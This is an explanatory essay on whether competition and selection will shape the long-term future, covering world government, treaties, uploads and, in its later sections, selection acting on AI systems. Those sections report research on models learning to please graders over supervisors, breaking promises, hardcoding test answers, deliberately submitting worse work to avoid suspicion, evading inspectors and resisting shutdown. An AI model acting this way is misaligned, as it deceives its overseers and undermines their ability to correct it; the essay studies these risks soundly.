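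His least familiar example is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose its followers must treat one another better than outsiders, and so offer each other prices 10% lower. Suppose also that keeping the code costs a trader 3% of what she spends. Joining then saves her money if followers make up more than 30% of the people she buys from. Above that level, self-interest could lead everyone to join, but until then the code would need people willing to make a sacrifice. If the code also required kindness, kind people would prosper without any government. This works only if traders can tell who really keeps the code.

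Distance makes enforcement difficult, because no police force could cross a galaxy in time to stop a crime. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist, before departure, a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to create only descendants who share that desire. The singleton could delay colonising space until it knew how to guarantee this. The proposal depends on copying motives, not just text, without error for millions of years.

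Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies, and a singleton would be the end of that trend. Some scholars are more confident. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, has called a world government "inevitable".

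Assadi reads the same history more cautiously, since no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government could also break up. Even if it lasted a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time before Earth can no longer support life. It is also hard to guess where such a government would come from. In AD 600, someone asking who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and missed the rise of Islam.

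### Assadi's three conditions and the lower bound

Assadi thinks a singleton is only one of the things that could save humanity from an evolutionary future. He asks whether there will be a world government, then whether strong multilateral coordination could do the job without one, and then whether a strong defensive advantage could make coordination unnecessary. If all three are missing, he sees no way for anyone to choose the future. This gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

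P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With illustrative figures, the bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. It is a lower bound because any of the three might exist and still fail, for example if a world government ruled badly or collapsed. The figure also assumes that humanity survives, and a 10% chance of earlier extinction would lower it to about 0.19. On Hear This Idea, Assadi put his own lower bound at roughly one in ten, but called the whole exercise "kind of goofy".

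The formula assumes that unrestrained competition always leads to an unchosen future. That is nearly true by definition if "unchosen" means that nobody was in a position to choose, which Assadi said in the interview was his main concern. But if it means that people would have rejected the result, the assumption is false, because competition might happen to produce something they would have welcomed, or Christiano's patient altruists might win. If there is a one in four chance of such an outcome, the probability of a future that people would have rejected could be as low as 0.16.

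The bound also depends on how confident one is in each of the three conditions. Someone who gave each an 80% chance would multiply the chances of failure, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, and get less than 1%. But the conditions may fail for the same reason, and the figures have to account for that. Countries that distrust one another too much to form a world government probably also distrust one another too much to keep a demanding treaty, so the absence of a world government is evidence that treaties are less likely to work.

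### Fishers, the ozone layer and remote islands

Hardin thought that only a state could stop people from ruining a resource they shared. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had managed shared resources themselves, and Assadi describes one of them, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, they agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats would not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got both good and bad spots. The fishers needed no police, because anyone who cheated would be in a spot that another fisher expected to use that morning.

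The fishers of Alanya had advantages that competing powers may lack. They could see anyone who cheated, they dealt with the same people every day, and a boat in the wrong place did limited harm before somebody noticed. A factory for copying uploads might be hidden, and could give its owner a decisive lead before anyone found it. Still, Assadi notes that farmers in Switzerland and Japan have shared common land for centuries without relying on the state to prevent overuse.

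Sovereign states have managed something similar. In the 1980s they agreed to phase out CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, and the campaign succeeded. But the states gave up fairly little, since companies could make other refrigerants and no country expected to dominate its neighbours by keeping the old ones. Agreements on carbon dioxide, where restraint is more expensive, have been much less successful. A treaty to stop an evolutionary future would have to forbid the practices that bring the greatest competitive advantage.

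Assadi's example of defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The islanders could go on foraging without winning a war or signing a treaty because no farming people could easily reach them. The sea protected them only until ships improved, and later inventions could remove other groups' defensive advantages too.

The expansion of the universe may eventually provide a more reliable barrier. In tens of billions of years, it will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. But competition could continue inside each group, and most of the race for resources would be over by then. Assadi pointed out in the interview that safe borders don't stop a race for unclaimed stars, which favours those who care most about winning it even if nobody fights. Defensive advantage therefore protects humane agents best once everything has an owner.

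### Limits on births

A state can also try to prevent overcrowding directly. The largest attempt was China's one-child policy, which ran from about 1980 to 2015, with exceptions for many rural families and ethnic minorities. Officials fined parents and forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised about 20 million people. Some parents aborted girls to make sure they had a son. By the mid-2000s, Chinese families were having about 118 boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. Assadi said on Hear This Idea that people who wrongly saw the modern world as Malthusian had done "great harm" through such policies.

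It is unclear how much the coercion reduced births. Chinese women were having nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1980, so most of the decline came before the one-child rule, though the government was already pressing couples to marry later and have fewer children. Births also kept falling after the government relaxed the limit. The policy shows that a powerful state can intrude on almost every family in a huge country for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that such intrusion is necessary to lower birth rates.

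Selection might undo even a successful limit on family size. If 1% of couples evade a two-child law and raise four, and their children do the same, the evaders become the majority after about seven generations. To prevent this, the state would have to catch nearly all of them, indefinitely, or stop their children from following their example. Other countries would also have to adopt the limit, or their populations would keep growing.

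A limit on copying uploads could be much gentler than a limit on human births, because a government could enforce it without forced sterilisation or abortion. But enforcement might require very thorough surveillance, since the government would have to know what every powerful computer was running.

### Deposits, inspectors and treaty machines

Treaties often fail for the same two reasons Fearon gave for war: the parties have private information, and they can't make binding promises. Assadi discusses technologies that might help with both problems.

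One way to enforce an agreement is escrow, in which a neutral party holds money that a country will lose if it breaks its word. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed this for environmental treaties, because a country that has already broken a treaty is unlikely to pay a fine voluntarily. Suppose a country has deposited $50 billion and could gain $30 billion by cheating. If it is sure to be caught, cheating loses it $20 billion. If the chance of being caught is only 50%, the expected penalty is $25 billion, and the country can expect to gain $5 billion by cheating. The deposit deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 60%.

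Assadi mentions a partial precedent. After the Iranian revolution, Americans and Iranians had large claims against each other's countries, and the two governments set up a joint body that settled claims out of Iranian money frozen in American banks. He recalls that it dealt with more than 90% of them. But those disputes were about money, which a fund can cover. If breaking a treaty could give one side control of the whole future, no deposit would be large enough, and that side might also gain control of the bank holding the deposit.

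Another problem with inspection is that it can reveal information that helps an enemy. The United States might like its rivals to know that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, but showing them where its weapons are could let them destroy the weapons. Some methods reveal less. A sniffer dog can detect a bomb in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside, and cryptographic "zero-knowledge proofs" let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi thinks such methods might one day let states prove only the facts that matter to a bargain. He also considers reliable lie detectors, which could show whether a leader means to keep a promise, but warns that technology might improve deception just as much.

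Rivals might build a machine together to enforce their agreement. Bostrom and Shulman have called such machines "treaty bots". A treaty bot could watch for violations and punish them automatically. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future leaders, though each would still have to trust that the other's engineers had not hidden a flaw in the machine.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, showed how hard that could be. Entrants wrote programs that looked harmless to expert readers but contained a hidden trick. The task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was based on an imaginary agreement between two countries to dismantle warheads. Inspectors would measure each object, and a program would compare the result with measurements of a known warhead. To protect military secrets, it would print only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to make the program print "yes"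 for fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winner's program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

Programmers can defend against some of these tricks with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Assadi reports that the winning trick might not have worked in a language designed for such proofs. But a proof can't show that both sides have understood the specification the same way, or that the sensors can be trusted. Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems will cooperate almost perfectly by reading each other's code, as some writers expect, because systems like today's may be no easier to read than brains.

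Wealth might do more than machines to help people reach agreements. Someone with a billion dollars gains little comfort from a second billion and has much to lose in a fight. If leaders feel this way, they should become easier to bargain with as the world gets richer. The same reasoning suggests that bargaining would get harder if incomes fell back to subsistence, so a treaty to prevent that would be easier to reach while people were still rich.

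### The risks of a world government

A world dictatorship would prevent an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, because somebody would have chosen what happened, but it could still be dreadful. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan, who wrote a book chapter on this danger, quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He argued that people who want to unite the world against some other threat should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

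In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders picks successors who believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let some of those successors learn from them or it falls behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without being overtaken.

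Ordinary people under a world government would also be unable to move somewhere better governed, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses. Bostrom adds that a badly run state today may be invaded or may improve by copying its neighbours, and that neither would happen to a bad singleton. A good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it so that people could still compare them and move between them.

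Caplan acknowledges that his figure is a guess. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the danger as serious but points out that several unlikely things would have to happen. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Still, even a moderate risk of tyranny could cancel the benefit of a world government. Suppose a campaign reduces the chance of having no world government from 0.6 to 0.5. With the other figures unchanged, Assadi's lower bound falls by 3.5 percentage points, from 0.21 to 0.175. If one in three world governments were tyrannical, the same campaign would raise the chance of tyranny by 3.3 points.

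Hanson worries that a world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he observes that industries and ecosystems keep producing new things while the firms and organisms within them age. Large software systems collect so many tangled connections that programmers eventually replace them, and legal codes become harder to change until someone like the emperor Justinian simplifies them. Industries dominated by a very few firms tend to innovate less. If a world government is more like a single firm than an open market, it may slowly lose the ability to correct its mistakes, with no competitor to replace it.

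These are analogies, and Hanson ends by asking which features cause decay and whether a simple, modular government could avoid it. A minimal singleton that did little except limit copying and prevent conquest would leave most competition in place, so it might decay more slowly. If it collapsed, its successors would compete, and selection would resume.

Hanson has since described the opposite danger in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He has long promoted "futarchy", a system in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. Futarchy might govern well enough to hold a world state together. But if that state's goal was to preserve itself and please its residents, it might block every rival while humanity lived comfortably but dwindled towards extinction.

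Assadi doubts that anyone can do much about the problem. He measures tractability as the difference between the risk if nobody acts and the risk after the best reasonable effort. If years of diplomacy cut the chance that coordination fails from 0.70 to 0.69, the bound falls only from 0.21 to 0.207. He is also pessimistic because the more competition shapes history, the less anyone's decisions do, including decisions to resist competition. But he acknowledges that some decisions, such as writing constitutions, have had effects for centuries. Of the three conditions, he prefers to promote coordination between states, because it would also reduce the risk of war and doesn't require anyone to hold absolute power.

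### Would people who could choose choose well?

Stopping the competition would let people choose their future, but they might choose badly. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, considers whether people in good conditions would come to agree on what is valuable and act on it. It counts an evolutionary future as one of several "blockers" that could prevent this, but finds such agreement unlikely even without blockers.

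People of very different beliefs now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. With much more power, they could pursue what they want for its own sake, and their aims would diverge. Someone who values only pleasure might turn herself into a being that feels constant bliss and wants nothing else, which someone who values the satisfaction of desires would regard as a terrible loss. The essay compares this to two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

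Greater wealth might make people more generous, because they would run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The very rich might also find new things to want, such as thousands of copies of themselves or more galaxies than their rivals.

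Forethought is more hopeful about bargains between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a small minority wants to create as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way while the minority took the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes one project can satisfy two groups. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create people who have both.

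Bargains work less well when both sides want as much of everything as they can get. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god can divide it, but neither can gain by trading with the other. Threats are a worse problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless he pays her. Because Bob cares about them, he loses whether he pays or refuses. Forethought says that, on many moral views, even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value if carried out, and it is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent them.

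The essay's standard is very high, because a future meets it only by achieving most of the value it could. MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average, and now says 5 to 10%. Ensuring only that kindness, friendship and music survive somewhere would require much less agreement than meeting that standard would. A bargain that gave humane people one galaxy and reliable protection would be enough.

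Humane people would still need something to bargain with, because the terms of any deal depend on how much each party controls at the time and on what would happen without an agreement. If selection had already reduced them to a thousandth of the population, the others might see little reason to offer them a galaxy.

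## Are AI systems subject to this kind of selection?

Nobody has made an upload, and nobody may ever do so, but companies and governments already copy AI systems in minutes, adapt them to new jobs and abandon the versions that perform badly. Several writers have therefore applied the Darwinian argument to AI. An upload would start with a human's affections, which selection might later remove, whereas selection could shape an AI system's values from the beginning.

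### Hendrycks's argument

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks was the first to state this version in full, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, because users such as banks, armies and teenagers want different things from them. Later versions resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, training data and designs. Versions also differ in fitness, because people adopt the ones that work best and rival companies imitate them. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Chrome's tabs and pop-up blockers drew users away from Internet Explorer, which Microsoft eventually replaced with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

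Browsers became more useful as they evolved, so the three conditions alone give no reason to expect harm. Hendrycks expects harm because scruples limit what an agent can do. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has all the first one's options and can also commit profitable crimes that nobody will detect. Even if such opportunities are rare, the second company earns slightly more, and others copy its instructions. Systems that are hard to do without have a similar advantage, because their owners are less likely to switch them off.

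Hendrycks doubts that the biological sources of kindness would protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Once AI systems are far more capable than humans, they may gain as little from cooperating with us as we gain from cooperating with ravens. Kin selection would favour kindness towards similar AI systems rather than humans. A careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because others will build less scrupulous systems and take its customers.

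This could happen quickly. By the earlier arithmetic, a type with a 1% disadvantage falls from 99% of the population to 1% in 919 generations. AI systems that redesigned themselves might produce a new generation every ten minutes, in which case the decline would take less than a week. If developers released a new generation every three months, the same decline would take about 230 years.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

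Part of the dispute depends on the difference between evolutionary and psychological altruism. An act is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it raises another's fitness and lowers the actor's own, whatever the actor feels. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder is an example. A psychological altruist wants others to do well for their own sakes. A father who loves his baby is a psychological altruist, but biologists don't count his care as evolutionary altruism, because it leaves him with more surviving descendants.

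"Selfish" has the same two meanings, and Hendrycks uses the evolutionary one. He often counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI system takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed, whether or not the system intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later survey that draws on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. In one of its examples, an AI system helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder for people to understand. Under this definition, the help can be selfish even if the engineers welcome it and the system has no wishes.

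In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) object that such talk can mislead. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels cleverly manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, but we couldn't infer from this whether spaniels are selfish. Similarly, the AI systems that spread most are bound to be good at getting people to copy them, perhaps because they are helpful. Boudry and Friederich would call a system selfish in the ordinary sense only if it understood its situation and had its own survival as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers wanted. Such a system might well resist being switched off.

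Hendrycks therefore needs a further argument to show that systems that spread would also want to survive at our expense. His claim that people could lose influence doesn't depend on that argument, because people could lose influence to machines that want nothing for themselves.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from mating. Selfishness is common in wild animals because nobody chooses which of them reproduce, and those that look after themselves tend to leave more young. When people choose, the result depends on what they want.

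Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with biological evolution using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, small random changes accumulate along separate lines of descent, but AI engineers may redesign a system from scratch, and they mix lines of descent by borrowing ideas from rivals. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction in this way. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could deliberately select the most lethal AI systems.

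Deliberate selection by people can easily outweigh a small competitive advantage. Suppose deceptive AI systems attract more customers and so leave 5% more copies per generation than honest ones. If inspectors find and withdraw one in ten deceptive systems each generation, deceptive systems leave on average only 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many copies as honest ones, and deception gradually disappears.

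An intelligent system might work out what the inspectors want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular as an explanation of how AI becomes selfish, because a system would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking an effective response from developers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

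One possible reason is that inspection is imperfect. Suppose some systems also deceive in a subtler way that inspectors catch only 1% of the time. These systems leave about 1.04 times as many copies as honest ones (1.05 × 0.99), so they spread while the cruder deceivers die out. No system needs to plan this. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which applies to AI developers as long as they judge systems mainly by their behaviour.

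Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition would make AI developers careless. They point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial pressure. Passengers prefer airlines that don't crash, regulators set standards, and an airline with poor security can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety. But customers might never learn that an AI system had misled them, whereas a plane crash is obvious to everyone. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more ways to fail than a reactor because it has far more uses, and that engineers understand it less well. They reply that breeders didn't understand heredity either, though they also mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties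 by accident.

### When AI systems could go feral

A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that if the copies also varied, blind selection could begin and, over many generations, produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. Ordinary computer viruses already copy themselves, but most don't evolve because they have no source of variation.

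Selection of this kind could start through human error or deliberately. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners make more robots like themselves, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that people who worry about AI have neglected this danger and focused on a more doubtful one. Many of them expect any sufficiently intelligent system to protect itself and seek power because doing so helps with almost any goal. He thinks this expectation rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation, whereas Darwinian selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works on software as well as living things.

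AI systems that escaped human control might still avoid blind evolution by planning their own successors. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a "bumbling process" when it could design its descendants deliberately. This is a good point about a single system with no rivals. But if there were many such systems, each could plan carefully and still compete with the others, and those whose plans produced the most copies would get the largest share of the future. To stop the competition, the systems would need some agreement or authority, just as people would.

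### Selection inside a single model

Selection may also shape an AI system during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The competing types here are habits of thought within one model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence if the attempts that use it tend to score well.

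One such pattern is "reward-seeking", in which the model works out what the grader will reward and tries to produce it. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), some forms of reinforcement learning follow the replicator equation, which Crawford applied to altruists and fanatics. In the simplest case, the ratio of reward-seeking attempts to other attempts grows at a rate equal to the difference between their average scores.

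For example, suppose the model starts by seeking reward in 1% of its attempts, and these score 0.3 points higher than the rest. If the gap never changed, reward-seeking would rise to 99% of attempts after about 31 units of training. But the model also gets better at the tasks, which narrows the gap. If the gap halves every seven units, reward-seeking levels off at about 17% of attempts; if it halves every fourteen, reward-seeking levels off at about 81%.

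The variety of tasks can affect how fast the gap closes. Asking what the grader wants can help on any task, whereas a trick for solving one kind of puzzle may not help with others. If developers spread the same amount of training over more kinds of task, the model gets less practice at each but can practise reward-seeking on all of them. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a more detailed toy model and finds that reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting point if training is diverse enough. The essay lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking and that learning to please graders is separate from learning the tasks.

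Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments by measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several models and training methods.

### Evidence that models learn to please the grader

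It is hard to tell whether a model seeks reward, because seeking reward and following the developers' intentions lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and finishing the task.

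The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In 14 other coding tests, the models sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

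These results complicate the comparison with dog breeding. The developers fully controlled which behaviour they reinforced, yet their model still broke promises when it predicted the grader would approve. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training is enough to prevent this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve gets full marks and leaves training nothing to correct. They also cite a case Anthropic reported, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

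None of this shows that models want to survive or leave copies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations, and reports that current systems increasingly behave as if they had them, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into their code. But a model that cares only about its current score has no reason to care whether anyone runs it again. It would maximise fitness in the Darwinian sense only if it sought good scores in order to spread itself. Redwood Research's earlier post *Fitness-Seekers* says such motives are far from certain to arise, partly because developers can change their training methods so that well-behaved models score nearly as well.

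### How far training resembles reproduction

Training has a counterpart to each of Lewontin's conditions. Variation comes from the different things a model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that the grader can only judge what the model does, so a kind motive that never influences an attempt can't spread, however well it would have scored. The starting mixture also matters because patterns that are already common have an advantage, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes as a "rich-get-richer" effect.

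Traits can also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train new models on answers that older models wrote. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the training examples that display such traits often works surprisingly badly. In some cases they removed both traits by having a different teacher model answer a small set of questions, but the traits remained when they simply left those questions out. Heredity can also help developers, because if they can train good conduct into one teacher, they can pass it on to later models more easily.

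Training differs from natural selection because there is no population of competing organisms inside a model. Habits of thought don't have offspring that need food, so nothing in training corresponds to a Malthusian equilibrium. The training program calculates which adjustments should raise the score, rather than relying on random mutations. Developers can alter the scoring at any time, and the selection stops when they stop training. A high score also differs from fitness, because a habit of thought can score well in training and later make the model so unreliable that its developer withdraws it.

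The Price equation divides any change in a population's average trait into a part due to differences in reproduction and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. It doesn't refer to genes, and Hendrycks uses it to extend Darwinism beyond biology. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes a single law for learning algorithms and natural selection. But as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* observes, the Price equation is a form of accounting. It breaks a change into parts but can't predict whether honesty or deception will spread.

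### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments now serve human needs fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee to office workers because they have wages to spend, and they have wages because their employers need them. If AI systems did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere.

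Competition selects among companies and states as well as among AI systems. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems make faster decisions, as in Bostrom's story of the outsourcers. Wages fall for the same reason they would among uploads. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human workers, but they face few such costs with AI systems. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, so employers have fewer humans to hire.

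Voters could respond with taxes and regulations, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, much as Bostrom does. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose that people's incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, so their share of it falls to 2% of what it was. They can buy twice as many manufactured goods if the prices of those goods stay the same, but only a fiftieth as much land if its price rises as fast as the economy. Energy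 and raw materials could also become too expensive for them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption could fail if, for example, mass unemployment caused a political crisis while most voters and soldiers were still human, or if companies lost so many customers that they could no longer pay for new AI systems. An interruption would give people a chance to change course, though a crisis could also bring a worse government to power.

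Ownership might protect some people, as Caplan forecasts for landowners. Kulveit and colleagues allow that humans could stay rich through shares, redistribution or a guaranteed income. But a guaranteed income depends on a government willing to keep paying it, and shares depend on courts that keep enforcing the owners' rights.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test of whether governments neglect people whose labour they don't need. Some have given citizens little political power, which fits the argument, but several Gulf monarchies have paid for generous health care, schools and public jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government can serve its people without depending on their taxes, at least for some decades. But all these states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and an AI-run state might not.

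## Would a world shaped by fitness be a bad one?

Humane values could disappear without making the world bad. Minds that had never heard of friendship might still take great delight in mathematics. A world where kindness survived could also be terrible, if a few million kind people lived among trillions of miserable workers. So anyone who expects selection to remove humane values still has to work out how good or bad the result would be.

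We can't judge whether a world is good by how fit its inhabitants are. In Bostrom's example of a plague, the germs would be fitter than the mammals they killed. Few people would openly argue that whoever wins the competition deserves the world's resources, but Bostrom suspects that the idea survives in milder forms, such as deference to a "natural order". The plague example doesn't show that winners are always worse than losers, so we have to look at what the winners' lives would be like.

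### A crowded world that its residents might like

The most detailed description of such lives is Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines trillions of uploads, mostly copies of a few exceptionally able and hard-working people, who earn barely enough to rent the computers they run on. But they live in virtual worlds, where a palace costs no more than a hut and nobody has to be hungry, dirty or ill. Most of their jobs require some thought, and poverty brings little shame because almost everyone is equally poor.

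They could also retire on very little money. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes an upload who costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. Running her at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents a year, which is what her savings earn at 1% interest. She can live on the interest indefinitely, although she experiences only one week every nineteen years.

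Holidays are harder to evaluate. Suppose one upload spends every day on holiday, and each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, puts them to work, and deletes them that night. Every worker remembers a life of leisure, but 1,000 of every 1,001 days these minds live through are working days. Whether this world is pleasant depends on whether we count what people remember or what they experience.

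Hanson advises readers who dislike this future to look at it first from its inhabitants' point of view, and to listen to their criticisms of our era. He also notes that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived close to subsistence. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), replied that no parents would feel better hearing that their child faced the same fate as almost every animal that ever lived. The absence of hunger and disease in Hanson's world is a much better argument for it than the long history of poverty.

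### Would owners use pain?

Caplan doubts that uploads would be free to enjoy any of this. A free worker would quit if her employer tortured her, but the owner of an upload who can't quit could threaten her with hunger, exhaustion or death. In a follow-up for Econlib (2016), Caplan cited the physicists who built Stalin's atomic bomb in fear of execution.

Caplan (2016) argued that slave owners in the past avoided the most extreme threats partly because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. With uploads, he argued, an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and demand the same from every other copy. The owner could also choose docile people to copy.

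Hanson had already disputed Caplan's view in *The Future of Slavery*, a review of research on slavery published on Overcoming Bias. Owners have mostly relied on pain for simple work that they could easily watch, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Where a job needed judgement or initiative, they usually gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. Most jobs in the future Hanson predicts are complex, so he expects terror to be inefficient in most of them. He adds that slaves have usually been a minority, about 10% of people in the Roman Empire and the American South. That figure is far too low for the South, where about a third of the population was enslaved in 1860.

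Hanson and Caplan both accept that competition would favour whichever arrangement gets the most work out of each upload, as Hanson noted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. They disagree about what makes skilled people productive. Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research showing otherwise. Caplan's example of Soviet physicists building the bomb under threat of being shot is weak support, because Stalin also rewarded the leading physicists with money and houses, and they had stolen American designs to work from. The Americans had built the first bomb in about three years without such threats.

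Caplan's readers also pointed out a practical difficulty. If uploads think a thousand times faster than humans, an owner who inspects them once a day leaves them alone for nearly three years of their time between inspections. Fast overseers could watch them instead, but somebody would have to motivate the overseers.

Historical evidence supports Hanson's side of this argument for ordinary skilled work, but he admits that it offers little assurance. The first uploads would probably be successful volunteers from a society that forbids slavery, but attitudes could change afterwards. If the law then allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved upload could fill every job in which terror worked best.

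### Minds that want only to work

Alexander describes a bleak future that requires no cruelty. He concedes that a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by how happy people are, would find it hard to object to uploads who enjoy working eighteen hours a day. But the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* also have plenty of food and full employment. Alexander says his values may be "provincial and arbitrary", but they are his, and he would make any sacrifice to defend them.

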